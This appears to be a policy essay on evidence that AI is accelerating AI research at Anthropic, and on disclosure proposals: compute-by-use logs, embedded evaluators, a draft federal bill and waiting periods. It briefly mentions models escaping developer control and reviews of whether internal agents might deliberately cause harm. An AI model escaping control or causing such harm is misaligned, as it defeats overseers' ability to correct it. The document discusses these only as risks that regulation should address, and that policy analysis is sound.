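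By August, Anthropic's internal evidence of the speedup was clearer than its public account. METR compared the company's public risk report with a private version and other non-public data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even a careful reader of Anthropic's voluntary reports would therefore have underestimated its pace.

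In September Anthropic published its index of automated research, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason for caution. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the lab progresses. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection extends the trend far beyond the level it had reached by August.

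In its system cards, Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by at least 1.5 times (Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment) and 1.7 times (Haiku 5.5, in the weeks that followed). A reader who trusted the cards would already have known most of METR's headline finding when it appeared. METR added an outside judgement, coverage of newer models and an estimate of how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

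### What Anthropic told investors

A few days before METR published, Anthropic amended its share-offering filing. It warned that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments it wrote for itself.

Anthropic also told investors that AI could speed up its model development faster than the company could build and test safeguards. It admitted that it had not always recognised significant accelerations immediately and might not in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A government that receives a few figures a year would probably notice a change of pace even later than a company with all of its own data.

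Anthropic said that none of its current models had passed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on her colleagues' report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed it. Both were applying a standard that Anthropic had written and would interpret.

The filing is the only disclosure in the table made under a legal duty to disclose risk. American securities law requires a company selling shares to tell investors about material risks, and companies that hide one can face lawsuits. That law produced a plainer public warning about automated research than the laws written for AI had. But a private lab with no plans for a public offering would not have to file anything similar, and a filing for investors need not include any measure of research speed.

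### What public benchmarks showed

Outsiders can also measure progress without the labs' help by testing released models. Such tests did find an acceleration, but it came too early to be the one METR measured. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Capabilities Index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete shows a similar acceleration of 40%, dated to October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

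Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of AI capabilities. On three, separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models fitted the data best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

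METR's estimate uses a baseline period that begins in March 2024, about when the public acceleration started, so the doubling at Anthropic seems to have come on top of the industry's earlier speed-up, unless Anthropic was slow to benefit from reasoning models and caught up later. Public benchmarks cannot show whether that happened because they cover only released models.

Sales figures could mislead outsiders in a different way. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year throughout, and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, which could happen without either company growing faster.

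### What governments may know in private

Only the companies and agencies concerned can see what labs file confidentially with governments. Anthropic may have described its acceleration in a quarterly summary to California or in an answer to the European Commission, but the public cannot confirm this or rule it out. Anthropic's published reports are a poor basis for guessing, because METR's comparison of its two August reports found that the public account left out much of what the company's private evidence showed.

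Officials may not have known much about the acceleration. McCandlish counted policymakers among the outsiders who struggle to see the pace of progress. thezvi urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, so he must think Congress does not have it. Neither remark shows what any particular agency had received. But if an agency did learn of the acceleration from a lab's filing, the lab must have volunteered the information or answered a specific question about it, since METR found that growth in training compute was not the cause.

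### What is known about OpenAI and Google

METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so there is no comparable outside measurement of any other lab's pace. OpenAI has published its own figures on how often its agents succeed at research tasks, and says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. It has not opened its internal data to a published review like METR's.

The best outside guesses rest on less evidence. In spring 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. This estimate is narrower than METR's because it covers only engineering, not the lab's overall progress. The author expected Anthropic to be gaining more than OpenAI, partly because its best internal models were more useful for engineering. A commenter on the Redwood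 Research blog challenged this, having found OpenAI's public coding models better at difficult problems and Claude better at long, routine ones. Neither could resolve the disagreement without seeing how the companies used their internal models.

Outsiders have even less evidence about the pace of Google's research. Google took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, the 2026 review of internal-use risk at four companies, but that review examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company, not how fast the companies were progressing. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. If Google's research had doubled its pace this year, outsiders would have to infer it from the models Google chose to release.

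## What would a report have to contain to show acceleration?

METR had to establish that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, that extra training compute did not explain the change, and that AI explained much of it. A report would need figures on all three, updated on a fixed schedule. In the second half of 2026, researchers, campaigners and Anthropic made proposals that would cover parts of this.

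### Compute by use

The most detailed proposal is a four-step scheme that Larsen and Dean set out in November. AI companies would publish how they divide their compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, in GPU-hours, another name for chip-hours. Each entry gives the type of chip and the time. For research it also gives the job's owner, code and datasets. For inference it gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the results later feed into training. Entries point to each other, so the record of an experiment identifies the agent that started it.
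2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and staff then label each job by whether it improves the capabilities of the company's models. Experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models and the inference that supports this work all count. So does work that helps both safety and capabilities. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.
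3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It adds its method, an estimate of the error, the conversion ratios for chips, and descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not label as capabilities work. It picks these at random, with bigger projects more likely to come up, so that readers can judge the labels.
4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion ratios in the second step can greatly change the share of compute attributed to research. Suppose a lab's researchers use 4 million hours on new chips while its customers use 10 million hours on H100s. If all hours count equally, research is 29% of the total. If an hour on the new chip is worth two hours on an H100, the share is 44%, and if it is worth 2.5, the share is 50%.

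Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with two disclosures, one from a company going at full speed and one from a company that has deliberately slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
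| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The scheme is mainly meant to make a slowdown enforceable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think the basic version of the disclosures is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that an improved version would have an error of about 6%.

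Disclosures like these would have revealed the shift in the earlier cloud example, where the lab moved chips from customers to its agents without changing the cloud company's totals for training and inference. If all the lab's agents worked on capabilities, its own disclosure would have shown the capabilities share rising from 59% to 79%, far more than a 6% error could explain. Fortnightly reports would also show a trend within a couple of months, though one large training run could distort any single fortnight.

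However, the share can stay constant while research speeds up. A lab that doubles its total compute and keeps using 66% of it for capabilities research has doubled its research compute, so officials also need the total. And if agents take over experiments that staff used to run, on the same chips, neither the share nor the total will change.

If Anthropic had been publishing since 2025 its total compute and the share used for research, the figures would have helped to settle whether spending on compute drove its gains, as METR's critics think. They would have shown how much faster research compute was growing, but not that the models were improving twice as fast, because they don't measure results.

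Anthropic's share-offering filing already gives a rough split of its compute spending by purpose. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. So the company can already account for compute by purpose in a document that carries legal liability. But the figures are in dollars, so they change with chip prices, and a single line for research covers training runs, agents and safety work.

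### How much of the research AI does

In an October 2026 RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues list three things that labs do not systematically report: the share of research that AI performs, the compute used for experiments that AI directs, and how far model improvements trace back to ideas from AI.

The second figure would be the easiest to add to a compute report. Larsen and Dean's log already records which agent started each experiment, so a company could add up the relevant hours in minutes, although the published shares would leave them out. The figure would need careful wording, because an agent that starts a job after a researcher told it exactly what to run has not directed the experiment.

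Anthropic's index of automated research is the best available test of the first. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, so the index would have been near zero for the first few months of the acceleration. This matters less because METR thinks other causes mattered more than AI in late 2025. The index rose during the period when METR thinks AI was becoming the main cause.

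Turning such a share into a pace is harder. Suppose that 26% of the work means 26% of the time it used to take, that AI does its part instantly, and that people do everything else at their old speed. The lab would then move

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

which is well short of a doubling. The rest of the gain would have to come from work that AI assists without leading, or from extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. An official who saw only the 26% could not tell. Surveys of staff productivity err in the other direction, since the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls went with only a twofold change of pace.

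Tracing improvements to their source would give the most direct evidence, but it requires judgement. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for 20 ideas, pick one and rework it until it succeeds. Instead of giving a percentage, a lab could list the changes that contributed most to its newest model and describe who proposed, tested and approved each one. METR used similar evidence, including data on which staff were responsible for which advances.

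The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). DiMolfetta presents it as a way to give Washington a closer look while the White House's Super Intelligence Force works out its relationship with developers. MeriTalk reported that incident reporting is a central priority of the task force, so the framework would fill a gap in its agenda.

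If companies had been required to describe their use of AI, officials would have learned early in 2026 that Anthropic's agents were writing code and running experiments. Whether they would also have learned of the acceleration depends on whether companies had to give numbers, because a description of agents "assisting with research" could be equally true in January and in December.

Chan and colleagues' comparison of internal inference with customer inference, described earlier, needs only two numbers. In the cloud example, the lab's agents used 5 million chip-hours in January against 30 million for customers, a ratio of 0.17. By December the ratio was 1.33 in the version with many more agents, and 0.67 in the version where the lab also ran more experiments. The capabilities share was 79% in both, so officials could tell the two versions apart by the ratio but not by the share. The ratio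 can also rise because a lab has lost customers, so a report should also give both amounts.

### Progress per unit of compute

None of these figures measures how fast a lab's models improve. To measure that, officials need results, preferably ones that separate the effect of better methods from the effect of bigger runs.

OpenAI has offered one such measure. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the figure could help pace frontier AI development. A base model is one that has only been through pre-training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

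Perplexity is practical for a regulator because a lab can compute it for any model, released or not, and it changes smoothly, while benchmark scores can jump suddenly. If the lab also reports each model's training compute, officials can see whether the same number of operations produces a better model than it did a year ago. They would have to choose the test text in advance and keep it out of the training data.

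But perplexity covers only pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-5 gained most of its advantage from reinforcement learning and other post-training, which its base model's perplexity would not have shown. A report that left out reinforcement learning could miss much of an acceleration that began after reasoning models arrived.

### A form that would show a change of pace

Together, these measures would fit on one page. The table shows what an invented lab might file over three quarters.

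| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, in million H100-hours | 200 | 240 | 288 |
| Share for capabilities research | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of experiment compute in jobs that agents directed | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score (first quarter = 100) | 100 | 76 | 44 |
| Score of the best internal model on a fixed index | 150.0 | 153.4 | 158.8 |

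The lab's best model gained 3.4 points in the first interval and 5.4 in the second (bottom row), so it improved about 1.6 times as fast in the second interval. Faster growth in research compute doesn't explain this, because research compute grew by the same 20% each quarter (first two rows). The gain came from efficiency, as the compute needed for the same result fell by 24% and then by 42% (fourth row). Agents were taking over experiments at the same time (third row).

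An official who received only a training compute figure from this lab would have seen steady growth. With the full form, the official would have good reason to suspect internal acceleration by October, though not proof. Better methods and heavier use of agents can coincide by chance, for example when a researcher makes a discovery unaided. Three quarters of data is also a short series for scores this noisy.

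Anthropic could probably have filled in most of this form, since it gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, efficiency data and compute figures. Quarterly filings starting in late 2025 might have shown officials the change by mid-2026, several months before METR published. The score row would matter most, and it would have to include unreleased models, as METR's estimate did.

### Embedded evaluators

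A form cannot ask a follow-up question, and METR needed people inside Anthropic to explain the company's data.

The idea of permanently placing outsiders inside labs gained ground in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, the evaluators would have continuing, employee-like access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could study how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

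On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Every frontier company would be required to have embedded evaluators. Under his proposed wording, they would judge whether safety practices and risk controls are adequate and work as described.

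That job does not obviously include measuring research speed. An evaluator might spend a year checking how a lab monitors its agents and never ask how much the agents have sped up its research. But someone with this access could get every figure in the form above and question the people who produced them. The METR review shows that outsiders with good access can detect an acceleration, but it took 11 weeks and began about ten months after the pace had changed. An evaluator already in place in late 2025 and told to track the pace could have reported much earlier.

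It is unclear how much access evaluators get. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but finds that neither has given evaluators fully employee-like access, because even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to protect. The results also go first to the evaluator and the company. Unless a law requires evaluators to report to an agency, officials may learn about an acceleration only when the public does.

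### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that would create such a channel. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The evaluators would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department within 72 hours. Companies would also have to test their models, publish safety plans, issue public reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents.

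The June framework on which Anthropic based the bill covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. This coverage suits the problem better than California's because the spending test would include a rich lab with no products, which California's revenue test leaves out of the state's rules on internal use.

The bill's list of dangers is narrower. The government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. If the 72-hour duty covers the same dangers, as its wording suggests, it would not apply to an evaluator's finding that a lab had doubled its research speed.

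The evaluator's regular reviews could still cover it, depending on the standards the Department set. As Baker Botts summarises it, the draft would probably not have brought METR's finding to officials any sooner.

The bill could even remove a better source, because it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. California's recommendations of November 2026 include quarterly disclosure of the compute that companies use to automate AI development, which is closer to what an official needs than anything in the summary of Anthropic's bill. In a later essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei instead writes that a federal bill should primarily set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Baker Botts calls the bill an early draft, so the override of state laws may change.

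### A waiting period

Amodei's speed limit would limit the acceleration directly. A lab that finished training a model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. The passage, which Lifland (2026) reproduces in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum from code for filtering data to models that build their successors unaided, and presents the waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two.

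Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

For example, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it. If training had finished just before that date, a 14-day wait would have left four weeks of research use before the announcement. A 60-day wait would have delayed that use until 25 April, after the announcement.

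Lifland estimates that if companies applied a 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland also thinks Anthropic's six-week postponement of a large pre-training run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its dangerous end, so 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

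A waiting period would give an agency less information than a report. If the law required registration, the agency would learn the date on which each new frontier model finished training. Shrinking gaps between those dates, such as six months, then four, then two, could hint at a faster cycle. But labs also release models in bursts for commercial reasons, and the dates don't measure how much better each model is. The dates alone would not have revealed Anthropic's acceleration.

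An agency would also need compute records to enforce the rule. Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that almost any limit on AI research, including a delay before internal use, depends on verified disclosures of compute allocation, because outsiders could not otherwise tell how a lab was using its chips during the delay. If he is right, a law requiring such a delay would also lead to better compute reports.

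A lab could also use the wait to compare its research with and without the new model and report the difference. This would be close to a controlled comparison, which a survey of staff can't provide. Fourteen days is probably too short to see a change in overall progress, but long enough to count experiments. The result would show only what the newest model adds, because researchers would keep using older ones.

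### Objections to wider disclosure

Labs' strongest objection is that detailed reports would expose trade secrets, and this concern was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's review. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists trade secrets among the risks companies should manage if they agree to slow down together.

How much this matters depends on which figures a lab has to publish. A competitor learns little from a capabilities share of 60%, and investors in Anthropic can already read something similar. The efficiency figures are more sensitive, because rivals could infer from a sudden improvement that there is a large discovery worth looking for. A lab could file those with an agency in confidence and publish the rest. The drawback of confidentiality is visible in California, where outsiders cannot tell whether companies' summaries mention faster research.

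A related worry is that disclosure would help China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are about six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They follow by training on the output of American models, copying methods that American labs have already proven, using the same training environments and, in some cases, spying. Figures on compute allocation would not help with most of this, but descriptions of research methods would make copying easier. A reporting rule should therefore ask for amounts and results, and leave the methods for an evaluator to read on site.

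Holland & Knight warn that, under antitrust law, coordinated commitments to slow down can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. A law requiring each lab to report separately to the government would need no agreement between rivals, which is one reason to prefer it to a voluntary industry scheme.

The burden on companies would be heavier than under the quarterly notices of 2024. Larsen and Dean's log would cover every job on every chip, and companies would need staff to label the jobs and auditors to check the labels. But only a few very large companies would have to do it, and they already track their compute to run their clusters and prepare their accounts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a sensible test: a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to matter. The Institute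 for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, is unsure whether deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm, yet Fist, Khan and colleagues still put more visibility into automated research first on their list. The one-page form would pass their test more easily than the full log.

Companies may also game whatever they have to report. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another of its own. Numbers are harder to game than narrative, but a lab that expects limits on its research has a reason to choose definitions that favor it. Larsen and Dean propose using liability to deter this. They would first put the disclosures in the framework that California requires, then move them into financial filings or a regulation with real penalties,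 because they expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if a false one could land them in court. Requiring several measures would also make gaming harder, since a lab that understated its agents' compute would still have to explain why its internal scores were rising so fast.

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, objects to the premise. He separates weak recursion, in which a technology is used to make more of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its own successor. Metalsmiths who used iron to make better iron and railways that carried materials for more track are examples of the weak kind. AI researchers have used AI in the same way for years, and Ball fears that policy will come to treat this ordinary practice as suspect. He adds that labs' safety work depends on the practice, since they use AI to monitor agents and strengthen security.

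Ball's distinction is a good guide to what a report should measure. A count of AI-written code would make every large lab look alarming and would hardly change when something important happened. The share of experiments that agents direct and the number of decisions that no person reviewed would reflect his distinction better. Ball supports embedded evaluators, transparency about safety practices, and audits, and objects mainly to banning the use of AI to improve AI.

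A reporting duty bans nothing, but his worry has some basis, because the same people often propose reports and limits together. Larsen and Dean want disclosure in order to move compute away from capabilities research, and California's recommendations pair quarterly disclosure with a possible cap. A lab that expects its figures to become a cap will resist reporting them. Congress could reduce that resistance by requiring reports first and voting on any cap later, when it would have several quarters of data to judge whether one was necessary.
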